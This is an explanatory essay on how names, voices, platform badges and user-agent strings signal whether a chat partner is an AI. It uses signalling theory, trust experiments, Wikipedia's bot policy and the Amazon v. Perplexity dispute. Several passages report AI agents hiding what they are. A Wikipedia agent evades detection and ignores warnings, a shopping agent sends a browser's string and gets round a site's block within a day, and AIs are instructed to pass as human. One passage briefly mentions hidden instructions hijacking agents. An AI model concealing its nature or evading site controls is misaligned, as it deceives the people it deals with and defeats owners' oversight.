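# Names, voices and personas as signs of whether one is dealing with an AI or a human

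## How a name, a voice or a manner can show what is speaking

People who cannot see whom they are dealing with rely on signs such as a name, a voice or a way of writing. They once used these signs only to work out who was speaking, or what sort of person it was. Now that businesses and private users put AI systems into chats, phone calls and comment threads, people also use these signs to judge whether they are dealing with a person at all.

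A customer might open the helpdesk chat on a shop's website at three in the morning to ask about a missing parcel. A second later, the customer gets a reply signed "Emma", with an apology and a promise to look into it. The same text could come from an employee on the night shift or from a language model that the shop has told to use that name, mention three years in the job and keep the tone light.

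The shop is the *operator*, the business or person who deploys an AI system and writes its standing instructions. The name, the invented career and the light tone make up a *persona*, the identity and habits that the operator instructs the system to present. A *cue* is anything the customer uses to work out what is typing, whether or not anyone meant it to inform. The one-second reply is a cue because hardly anyone types two sentences in a second, though nobody at the shop chose that speed to show that an AI was typing. The name is a cue too, but it is also a *signal* because the operator displays it to inform or influence the customer.

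Judith Donath, who studied online communities at the MIT Media Lab, draws this distinction in a draft chapter, *Signals, cues and meaning* (2011). Her example of a cue is the carbon dioxide in a person's breath, which leads mosquitoes to the person even though the person isn't trying to tell them anything. Senders eventually drop a signal that nobody heeds, because it no longer benefits them, whereas people go on breathing out whether or not there are mosquitoes nearby. A cue can also become a signal. *The Indexical Voice*, a study of what voices reveal in humans and other primates, describes this happening over evolutionary time, when animals start to display or exaggerate a feature that previously revealed information unintentionally. A shop can turn reply speed into a misleading signal in an afternoon by adding a four-second pause and a row of blinking dots before each of Emma's answers.

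The pause is an *anthropomorphic cue*, a humanlike feature of a machine. So are a first name, a portrait, an "um" on the telephone and small talk about the weather. If the shop had called its assistant "ParcelBot", the customer would have seen a *machine name*, which identifies its bearer as software by its form or by a platform's rule. The ending "bot" works by *convention*, a shared practice that gives a sign meaning only because enough people follow it. A line above the chat stating that an automated assistant is answering would be a *disclosure*, which even a customer unfamiliar with the convention would understand. If there is neither a machine name nor a disclosure, the customer can make an *identity query* by asking whether Emma is a real person.

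A human name might make this customer trust the assistant more, and it might also make her think the assistant is human. People often confuse these two effects, but either can occur without the other. She can know that Emma is software and still warm to the name, or take Emma for a person and trust her no more than any other clerk. How well a sign distinguishes AIs from humans is relevant only to what she thinks Emma is.

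### Why some signs are hard to fake

In the 1990s Donath studied Usenet, a network of discussion groups where people knew each other almost entirely through text. In *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, Donath borrowed a distinction from biology to explain which claims were reliable there. An assessment signal requires the sender to have the trait it indicates. Only a strong stag can carry huge horns, for example, so a rival can judge its strength by them. A conventional signal is linked to the trait only by custom. Anyone can wear a T-shirt with "Powerlifter" printed on it, and if enough weak people do, the shirt stops being evidence of strength.

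"Emma" and "ParcelBot" are both conventional signals in this sense. An assessment signal of being human would be something that no machine could produce. For a long time ordinary conversation was such a signal because machines could not keep one up, and a natural speaking voice was good evidence for the same reason. But an assessment signal is reliable only while it is hard to fake. Tigers mark trees by scratching them, and a bigger tiger scratches higher. Donath repeats a biologists' joke that the marks would lose their value if small tigers learned to stand on boxes. Language models and speech synthesis similarly let machines imitate human conversation and voices, and it takes experiments to find out how much this has changed what listeners and readers can notice.

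Signs can also become less reliable without anyone being deceptive. On early Usenet, an address at an oceanographic institute made a posting about the sea more credible, because the people with such accounts were mostly researchers. Once the institutes gave accounts to all their staff, Donath observes, such a posting might come from a prominent oceanographer or a temporary receptionist.

People rely on conventional signals mostly because the signals take little effort to give and to check. An employer can read a résumé in a minute, while an interview long enough to expose a padded one takes an afternoon, which is worthwhile only if a bad hire would do real damage. The customer with the missing parcel, like someone hiring for a summer job, risks little by relying on a name. If Emma were asking her to move her savings to another account, she would have reason to insist on better evidence.

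In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a sign that people can choose to acquire will separate one type from another. In his example, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are and looks at their education instead. Workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who gets y* units is left with 2 − y*, compared with 1 for getting none, and so gets none if y* is above 1. A stronger worker is left with 2 − y*/2, and so gets the education if y* is below 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the stronger workers get the education, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be correct, even though education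 in this example doesn't make anyone more productive.

If education took the same money and effort for both groups, everyone offered the same wages would make the same choice about it, and a diploma would no longer show which group someone belonged to. Typing the name "Emma" is an extreme case, because it takes only four letters whether a human or an AI does it.

An honest sign does not have to be costly. Donath's Usenet paper relied on the biologist Amotz Zahavi's "handicap principle", which holds that waste makes a display believable. But Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call the idea erroneous and trace how it became accepted. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, showed mathematically that in a broad class of signalling games an honest signal can cost its sender nothing, or even benefit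 the sender, so long as cheating would bring no gain. Spence's model does not require waste either, since it depends on the difference between the two groups' costs.

Some experimental support comes from *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), in which 196 students in Budapest played a game. A computer secretly made each sender "high quality" or "low quality". Senders picked one of two signals, and receivers then decided whether to give the sender a resource worth 1,200 forints. Receivers succeeded only if they gave it to high-quality senders and kept it from the others. In one set of conditions, the stronger signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weaker one, more than they could win by bluffing, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. In the remaining conditions, the extra cost was the same for both types, or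 there was none. The researchers also varied whether high-quality senders paid for the stronger signal, sent it free or received money for sending it.

The difference in what the signal cost honest and dishonest senders affected honesty much more than the price itself. Where that difference existed, honesty was very high even when honest senders made money on the signal. The experiment used students playing for forints, which differs from a shop running a helpdesk. If the result carries over, identifying a bot as a bot doesn't have to be costly, as long as passing it off as a human called Emma costs the shop more than it brings in.

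### What keeps a free sign honest

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, whether true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to good outcomes and the view that it is never credible. Much depends on how far the sender and the receiver want the same thing. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, free messages can reveal everything the sender knows when the two have common interests, but convey no information when their interests are directly opposed. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled the cases in between, where the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies.

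In the helpdesk chat, an operator may well gain if customers take its AI for a person, but a person seldom gains by being taken for an AI. A claim to be an AI is therefore credible almost anywhere, while a claim to be human, which is just as easy to type, is weak evidence in any channel where AIs might make it too. Donath's example of the political bumper sticker is a good comparison. Hardly any driver wants to look like a supporter of a candidate he dislikes, so the stickers are honest without anyone policing them. Exceptions are possible for machines, such as a start-up whose staff secretly type the answers of its "AI" product, but such a business would be unusual.

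Where operators are happy for people to recognise their systems, a machine name is close to being a convention in the sense the philosopher David Lewis set out in *Convention*. On his first definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do, because the situation is one in which people need to coordinate. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls were once cut off after three minutes, and residents settled into a practice where the original caller rang back and the other party waited, though the reverse would have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists this arbitrariness among the conditions of Lewis's fuller definition, meaning that some other regularity would have served if people had followed it instead. The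 ending "bot" is arbitrary in the same way, since a green border would also work if every operator used it and every reader knew what it meant.

Lewis also considered what punishment adds. The highway patrol will stop Americans who drive on the left, but he thought this made no important difference, since nobody wants to drive into oncoming traffic. He also described a case in which many guests want to dress like the majority but would enjoy having a few oddly dressed people to sneer at. Everyone may still dress alike, yet Lewis denies that this is a genuine convention, because the guests' interests conflict. The case of an operator who profits from passing its AI off as human is even further from a convention. The operator would like every other bot to carry a label, since that makes its own unlabelled Emma more convincing. Enforcement therefore matters much more here than it does on the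 road. Some of Lewis's critics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, hold that he underrated sanctions as a separate way of upholding conventions. In the looser sense of a shared practice that gives a sign its meaning, machine names can remain a convention under this kind of pressure if the practice is enforced.

The condition for a free mark to survive fits on one line. Let R be what an operator gains from a chat when the customer recognises the system as software, and H what it gains when the customer takes it for a human. Let q be the chance that someone catches an unmarked system, and F the penalty. Since the mark itself costs nothing, a self-interested operator uses it only if

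R > H − qF.

If R is larger than H, the operator wants recognition and needs no watching. Otherwise, the expected penalty qF has to cover the difference. If passing for human is worth one euro more per chat, and inspectors catch one unmarked chat in a thousand, the fine has to exceed 1,000 euros. *Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath 2007) gives the example of a car siren. Anyone can buy one and speed through traffic with it, but sirens remain meaningful because society penalizes illegitimate users.

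Of the two terms in the penalty, q is probably the harder to raise, because catching anyone requires checking, and checking has drawbacks. Testing the man in the "Powerlifter" shirt means challenging him to a fight, which is dangerous if he really is a powerlifter. An identity query is safer, but a real Emma at the end of a night shift may dislike being asked whether she is a machine, and an AI instructed to pass for human may lie. It helps if someone other than the operator controls the mark. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of models, from verifiable disclosure, where a sender can stay silent but cannot lie, to cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty. A badge that a platform attaches to automated accounts is closer to verifiable disclosure than a name that the operator types in.

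The risk of losing a reputation can replace some of the fine. Spence deliberately wrote about job seekers, who are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. A shop that answers customers every day has such a reputation to lose, unlike a spammer who opens a new account each morning.

### What a mark is worth when it is there and when it is missing

A sign can be useful even if it is sometimes false. Some harmless butterflies have the warning colours of poisonous ones. While these mimics are rare, a bird that bites a brightly coloured butterfly will usually get a poisonous one and avoid the next, but this protection fades as the mimics multiply. Simple arithmetic can show how informative machine names remain once many operators have stopped using them.

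Suppose a channel has 1,000 accounts, 300 run by AIs and 700 by humans. Of the AIs, 60% have machine names. So do 1% of the humans, some as a joke and others by accident, such as someone with the surname Talbot whose username is "rtalbot". An account with a machine name then has a 96% chance of being an AI (180 of 187), and one with an ordinary name has a 15% chance (120 of 813). If operators lost interest and only 10% of the AIs had machine names, those chances would be 81% (30 of 37) and 28% (270 of 963).

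| Share of AIs with a machine name | Name on the account | AIs | Humans | Chance that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Machine name | 180 | 7 | 96% |
| 60% | Ordinary name | 120 | 693 | 15% |
| 10% | Machine name | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| 10% | Ordinary name | 270 | 693 | 28% |

A machine name such as "ParcelBot" is still surprisingly strong evidence that a customer is dealing with an AI. Five-sixths of the AIs that had such names have dropped them, yet four out of five accounts that have one are still AIs. But a customer now learns almost nothing from an ordinary name such as "Emma". Overall, 30% of accounts in such a channel are AIs. An ordinary name used to halve that probability, but now lowers it by only two percentage points.

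The difference comes from the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a sign occurs among AIs than among humans. At a ratio of 1, the sign is worthless as evidence. The ratio for a machine name starts at 60 (60% against 1%) and falls to 10. For an ordinary name, it starts at 0.40 (40% against 99%) and rises to 0.91, which is nearly 1. Multiplying the odds before seeing the sign by the ratio gives the odds after seeing it. For a machine name with a ratio of 60, odds of 3 to 7 become 180 to 7, as in the top row of the table.

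How strongly a machine name indicates an AI depends heavily on how rare such names are among humans. If humans rarely use them, the names are informative even when only a few honest operators give them to their AIs. If 10% of humans took machine names as a joke and 10% of AIs used them, the ratio would drop to 1 and the names would be useless as evidence. The absence of a mark is informative only if nearly every AI carries one. If 95% of AIs were marked, an ordinary name would leave a 2% chance of an AI, which is low enough for most purposes. A voluntary practice that half the operators follow would leave a much higher chance.

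The ratio also has to be applied to the channel's actual mix of accounts. If AIs ran 700 of the 1,000 accounts and 10% of those AIs carried the mark, an ordinary name would belong to an AI 68% of the time. Readers may be slow to notice such a change. Spence's employers learn how good each worker is after hiring and correct their beliefs for the next round, but the customer whose parcel turns up never learns whether Emma was an AI or a human. If the customer formed her habits when 60% of AIs had machine names, she may still assume that an ordinary name has a 15% chance of belonging to an AI when the true figure has almost doubled.

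### Measuring how well people tell the two apart

A machine name is either there or not, but most judgements about a voice or a writing style rest on an overall impression, and people differ in how readily they call something an AI. Researchers need a measure that separates the ability to tell from the readiness to accuse. The usual one is *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

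The hit rate is the share of AIs that a judge correctly calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of humans wrongly called AI. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The formula assumes that every account leaves an impression somewhere on a scale from humanlike to machinelike. The impressions from humans form one bell curve, those from AIs form another of the same width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the judge is guessing.

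Three hypothetical readers judge accounts by style alone in the original channel, where 30% of accounts are AIs. Anna calls 70% of the AIs and 30% of the humans AI, which gives her a d′ of 1.05 and makes her right about 70% of the accounts. Ben calls 93% of the AIs and 67% of the humans AI. His d′ is 1.04, so he can tell the two apart practically as well as Anna, but he is right only 51% of the time because he calls so many humans AI. Carl calls one account in ten an AI at random. His d′ is 0, yet he is right about 66% of the accounts because most of them are human. In an experiment that reported only the percentage of correct answers, Carl would rank well above Ben.

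## Names and badges that mark machines, and names that do not

The shop that called its helpdesk AI Emma could have chosen many other names. Some would give a stranger who saw only the name a strong clue about whether they were dealing with an AI, while others would give no clue.

Isaac Asimov's robot novels mark robots with an initial. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), a detective's partner, R. Daneel Olivaw, looks exactly like a man, and the "R." stands for "robot". Anyone who knows the custom can tell from the name what he is. Someone who doesn't might mistake the "R." for an ordinary initial, and Daneel can pass for human by leaving it out. An operator can drop the name "ParcelBot" just as easily, but far more people know what "bot" means.

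Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* whom a professor teaches to talk like a duchess. He explained that the program, like her, could be taught to speak increasingly well. But Eliza is also an ordinary woman's name, so someone who saw it signed on a letter could not tell from the name that a machine wrote it.

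Siri and Alexa sound like invented names to many people, though neither is. Dag Kittlaus, who co-founded the company behind Siri, has said that he knew it as a Norwegian woman's name and had thought of giving it to a daughter. Amazon has said that it chose Alexa as a reference to the ancient library of Alexandria, and also because the hard "x" helps a device pick the word out of ordinary talk. Few Americans had met a person named Siri before Apple put the assistant on the iPhone in 2011, so they soon associated the name with the software, while in Oslo it could as easily refer to a person. Whether a name indicates an AI also depends on where it is used. A voice that answers to "Alexa" from a kitchen speaker is an AI, but an email signed "Alexa" may well come from one of the many women with that name.

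Anthropic's Claude has an ordinary human name, so someone who gets an email from "Claude" cannot tell from the name alone whether the sender is a language model or a person. Some employees say the name honours Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, while others say a friendly man's name made a change from all the assistants with women's names.

A role word such as "assistant" seems more neutral, and Google chose it over a person's name for Google Assistant in 2016. But people work as assistants too. At the top of a chat window the word suggests software, mostly because an employee would normally give a name, while in an email signature it suggests a job. (Whether it satisfies EU disclosure rules is a separate legal question.)

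The scheduling service x.ai, a New York start-up unconnected with Elon Musk's later company, hid a clue in the name of its bot, Amy Ingram, whose initials are A.I. Customers copied Amy into an email thread, and the bot agreed a meeting time with the other person. The customers knew Amy was a bot, but the other person had not signed up for the service and had to notice the initials. Many humans share those initials, so a clue like this mainly helps people who already suspect they are dealing with a machine.

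Most of these makers chose names with the product's users in mind. They considered what the name honoured, how it sounded, whether a microphone could pick it up, and perhaps whether people would warm to it, which is a different question from whether people would mistake the product for a human. A mark that the operator cannot simply omit is much more helpful to someone who encounters the name without having chosen the product.

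### Marks that platforms enforce

Wikipedia has an unusually thorough system for identifying bots. Its bot policy requires anyone running a bot to give it a separate account with a name that makes the automation immediately clear, usually by ending in "Bot". The operator then describes the task in a public request, and a group of experienced volunteers typically allows a short supervised trial. If they approve the task, an official known as a bureaucrat adds the account to the "bot" user group, which editors call giving it the bot flag. The bot's page must prominently identify the operator's account, and the operator must repair any damage the bot does. Any administrator may block an account that does automated work without approval.

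The flag also benefits the operator by lifting some technical limits and, by default, hiding the bot's edits from the list of recent changes that volunteers watch. Bots without the flag are supposed to edit more slowly, because their edits fill up that list. In the inequality R > H − qF, Wikipedia raises R, the operator's gain from being open, as well as threatening a penalty. Wikipedia probably never had much trouble getting operators to be honest, since someone who writes a bot to repair broken links gains little by passing it off as a person.

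Other platforms enforce less, and some leave the whole matter to the account holder.

| Platform | Mark | Who applies it | Can a human have it? | How can software avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Name usually ending in "Bot", plus a flag | The operator picks the name and a bureaucrat sets the flag | Only by running an approved bot | By editing from an ordinary account, at the risk of a block |
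| Telegram | Username ending in "bot" | The operator, because Telegram won't register a new bot without it | Yes, by typing replies through a registered bot | By running an ordinary account or replying from a business owner's |
| GitHub | "[bot]" after the name | GitHub, for registered apps | Not in a username, which can't contain square brackets | By working through a person's account or a permitted "machine account" |
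| Discord | "APP" tag | Discord | Yes, by posting through an app | By automating a user account, which Discord forbids |
| Slack | "APP" tag | Slack | Yes, by posting through an app | By posting as a member who has authorised it |
| X and Mastodon | "Automated" label | The account holder | Yes, by switching it on | By leaving it off |

The tags on Discord and Slack show how a message entered the platform, not necessarily who wrote it. Some role-players on Discord use an app that deletes what they typed and reposts it under their character's name, so a human's words appear with the "APP" tag. AI-written content appears under a human's account more often, and this matters more. Telegram lets the owner of a business account connect a bot that answers customers from the owner's own account. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, an AI coding agent on a developer's laptop normally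 submits its work under the developer's name, sometimes with a line that credits the AI.

Bot labels on X and Mastodon appear only if the account holder adds them. Like a machine name that few operators use, a label is good evidence that an account is a bot, but its absence is almost no evidence that the account is human.

Language models have also made the stricter rules harder to enforce. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account of that name that began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, mostly on AI safety and forecasting, and created several articles. Its name combined a man's first name with a role word and did not end in "Bot". Volunteers who check new articles thought the writing looked AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then replied that it was an AI agent built with Claude and added a notice saying so to its user page, and an editor blocked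 it.

Some editors argued that Wikipedia's existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered such agents. Others pointed out that older bots caused trouble through speed and volume, whereas this one had kept to a human pace. The volunteers caught it by its prose. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which sent its edits through home internet connections, ignored warnings and did not disclose what it was, and they blocked that account as well. These two cases don't show how many others went undetected.

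Wikipedia's editors have since tightened their guideline on AI-generated text. The old version only banned using AI to write new articles from scratch, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one still lets editors use a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if a human reviews them and the model adds no content of its own. The stricter rule gives administrators more grounds for a block but does little to raise q, the chance of catching an unmarked agent, which still depends on a volunteer recognizing AI writing by its style.

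### The names that software sends to websites

Websites also need to tell whether their visitors are machines or humans. Each time a browser asks for a page, it sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the program. Crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, can put a machine name there. Amazon has a tool that fetches live information to answer its customers' questions, and it publishes the tool's string, which includes the name "Amzn-User/0.1" among the usual browser words. Amazon also lists the tool's internet addresses, so a website can check whether a visitor with that name really comes from Amazon.

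Without such a check, the string is as easy to fake as a signature in a chat, and browser makers had made it unreliable before AI agents arrived. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, explains that many websites search the string for a particular word and switch features off if it is missing, so makers of new browsers include the words that the sites look for. Chrome's string contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari" as well as "Chrome". Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string, and Brave does something similar much of the time. The browser makers wanted web pages to work for their users and were not trying to pass a machine off as a human, but the names lost much of their meaning as a result.

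AI agents have a stronger reason to avoid an honest string, because a website can use it to block them. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (November 2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the agent that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. A shopping agent that identifies itself at Amazon may gain nothing, unlike a bot on Wikipedia, which gains privileges by doing so. R is then close to zero, and only the expected penalty can deter the agent from using a false string.

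Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require every AI agent to include "Agent/" and its name in each request. An agent must not hide what it is by imitating the speed or pattern of human typing, or by solving the puzzles that websites use to keep machines out. It must answer truthfully if anyone asks whether it is a human or a computer, and it must stay away if Amazon asks it to.

PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) notes that these terms were still in the version of 14 August 2026. They rely on a string that anyone can forge. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, promotes an alternative called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. Without the secret key, an impostor can't produce a valid signature,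 so a site can safely admit the agents it trusts. But an operator who wants to hide an agent can leave the signature off, and the agent can then look like any other browser.

### The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity released a browser called Comet in 2025. People can use it by hand, like Chrome, or tell its AI agent, the Assistant, to do a task such as buying soap on Amazon. The Assistant then takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The requests to Amazon come from the user's computer and, when the user is logged in, from the user's account. Even if the string named Comet, Amazon could not tell from it whether a person or the Assistant was choosing the soap, unless the string changed whenever the Assistant took over.

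Perplexity's agent, Comet, sent Chrome's user-agent string. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising the agent (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). By his account, Amazon noticed the agent's activity in August, asked Perplexity to identify it and put up a technical block when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round the block. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to do so.

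Amazon sued Perplexity in November, and in its complaint called the company's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. It also argued that an agent inherits the permissions of the user it works for, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

On 9 March 2026, a district court barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended that order and then threw it out on 4 August. In the opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) placed the missing string "at the core of the dispute", but the judges decided the appeal on another point. The federal anti-hacking law that Amazon had invoked punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. On the facts before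 them, the judges held that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They reached the same result under a similar Californian law.

Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and to the record in this case, and added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The ruling therefore doesn't give AI agents a right to hide what they are. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place on 10 September.

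Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, objecting among other things that Muse did not identify itself while browsing.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's refusal to take part. It also argues that a shop that can recognise agents can watch for attacks on them. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a product photo, and an AI agent that reads them may obey them instead of its user. But the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of such risks limited. Only one example from Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

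Educated Guesswork replies that people are entitled to choose the software they browse with. If a shop can use its terms to make an AI agent identify itself, it could do the same to a browser that blocks advertisements, and then sue the browser's maker if the browser didn't. Amazon's interests also differ from its customers', because it sells places near the top of its search results and an agent can skip them. PPC Land puts Amazon's advertising revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $19.8 billion.

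The security argument is a good reason for Amazon to know when an agent is present, but a weaker reason to turn every agent away. Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself and let Amazon refuse it for any reason, so the maker of a shopping agent has a strong incentive to send Chrome's user-agent string instead. A rule that required agents to identify themselves but stopped shops from refusing them just for being agents would greatly weaken that incentive. It would also take away a choice shops now have about whom they deal with, so Amazon would be unlikely to accept it.

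Amazon's own practice is closer to Perplexity's reasoning than one would expect from the lawsuit. Its Amzn-User tool does give its name, but Amazon warns that, because a user can start the request, the tool may not follow all the instructions in robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may fetch.

### When words and voices leave the platform

A badge is attached to an account and a user-agent string to a connection, so copying the text leaves both behind. Suppose the shop also runs ParcelBot in its staff's Slack workspace, where everything it writes has an "APP" tag. An employee asks it for an apology to a customer and pastes the result into an email. The customer gets a message from a named person at the shop, and nothing in it shows that an AI wrote it. The employee hasn't removed a label or broken a Slack rule, because the tag was never part of the text.

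Wikipedia's volunteers have dealt with a large number of people pasting in chatbot text from their own accounts. According to The Wikipedian, they founded a project called AI Cleanup in 2023 because of this. A bot flag doesn't help, because the accounts belong to humans. It is also unclear how to label such text accurately. If an employee read a chatbot's apology to a customer, changed a line and would answer for it to her manager, "written by AI" would be true of most of the sentences but would mislead the customer about who was responsible for them.

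A phone call has even less room for a mark. In a chat window, the shop can display the name "ParcelBot" and a notice throughout the conversation. If it connects the same system to a phone line, the customer sees at most a number and a caller name, and neither has to show that the voice is synthetic. The system can announce at the start that it is an AI, but if the customer hands the phone to her husband halfway through, he misses the announcement and, unless he asks, can judge only by the voice and what it says.

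## What human names and disclosure do to trust and behaviour

A name like "Emma" might make customers trust a helpdesk AI, take it for a person, or find it more humanlike. Researchers usually measure the third effect by asking people to rate the AI on a scale from machine-like to humanlike. Someone who knows that Emma is software can still give it six out of seven.

In most experiments on human names, researchers tell participants at the start that they are dealing with an AI. These experiments can show whether a human name makes an AI more likeable or more trusted, but not whether it leads people to mistake the AI for a human. Many researchers also change the picture, tone or reply speed along with the name, so it's impossible to tell how much the name contributed.

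Two older studies have both limits. *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, put people in a driving simulator that imitated a self-driving car. They trusted the car more when it had a name, Iris, and a woman's voice than when it drove the same way without them. Nobody mistook the car for a woman, and the study didn't test the name separately from the voice. *Living Up to the Chatbot Hype* (2018), by Theo Araujo, compared a chatbot that had a human name and informal language with one that had a machine name and more formal language. People found the informal chatbot more humanlike and felt a stronger emotional connection to the company behind it.

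### A human name on its own

Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky varied only the name in one of four experiments on financial advice. Dolan (2026) describes the series in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*. In the first experiment, 301 people in relationships imagined that they had inherited $10,000 and chose between a risky fund and a safer one. Either their partner or an AI adviser then recommended the other fund. Participants were more willing to switch for their partner, mostly because they felt that the partner cared about them.

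The researchers then added an AI adviser called "Alex" and recruited 298 new participants, who were as willing to follow Alex's advice as their own partner's and trusted both more than an unnamed AI adviser. The experiment measured trust and stated willingness to take advice, and it offers no evidence that anyone thought Alex was human. No participant's savings were at stake, and Hermann cautions that people may act differently when they are.

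Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, also studied an AI financial adviser, but their 1,256 participants, most of them American, chatted with it. The adviser was called "David" or "bot#156", had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, and used a friendly or procedural style. The researchers tested all eight combinations, so they could separate the effect of the name from those of the picture and style.

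The name made no difference to how humanlike the adviser seemed. On a seven-point scale, the adviser averaged 3.86 when named David and 3.85 when named bot#156. The friendly style added 0.29 points and the photo added 0.20, though the photo's effect was borderline. None of the three features had a significant effect on trust, alone or in combination.

These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Hermann and Alberhasky compared Alex with an adviser that had no name, whereas "bot#156" is still a name of sorts. Their participants also knew little about Alex beyond the name and the recommendation, while people who chatted with David could judge his manner. A customer who exchanges a dozen messages with Emma can judge her manner too, so the name probably matters less to that customer than it did to people imagining an inheritance.

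Reani and colleagues also found that participants who rated the adviser as more humanlike trusted it more, which may explain why the idea of the trusted human name is so popular. Humanlike ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the feeling that the adviser meant well and 0.39 with confidence in its competence. The researchers interpret this as a sign that humanlike design raises trust indirectly. That is possible, and the indirect effect could have been too small to detect, since the friendly style shifted impressions by only 0.29 points. But people who enjoyed the chat may also have rated the adviser highly on everything, so the correlation alone is poor evidence that a shop can gain trust by renaming its bot.

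A human name can also change what people do without changing what they believe. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". Participants wrote longer answers to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most of them suspected that both were chatbots. They didn't trust Sam significantly more, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. The sample was very small, and the chatbots differed in how they were introduced as well as in name, so these findings are only suggestive.

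### A name as part of a humanlike design

Businesses rarely change only an AI's name. A shop that wants an AI called Emma to seem like a person will probably also give it a portrait and a warm tone. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested such combinations in two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

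The researchers first asked 1,100 people to chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Almost 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike. Asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 23% the speed of its replies. Hardly anyone brought up consciousness or a soul, though 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a question suggested the idea.

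The second experiment had 2,400 participants in six countries and used four versions of the chatbot. One set of changes gave it a name ("Alex" in English and a local equivalent elsewhere), a human emoji instead of a robot one, informal language and less regular reply times. The other set made it warmer and more empathetic, and had it ask friendly follow-up questions. The version with both sets scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale than the version with neither.

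To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points worth real money. Participants could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever it received, and the chatbot then decided how much to send back. People sent practically the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, and the statistics rule out all but a very small difference. But they sent more messages to the most humanlike version.

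This is good evidence that making an AI more humanlike doesn't automatically make people trust it more, though the game was a demanding test. The researchers had told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, and a friendly name is a weak reason to hand money to a self-interested player. That differs from trusting Emma to know when a parcel will arrive. All four researchers did the work at Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but they published the data and the conversations.

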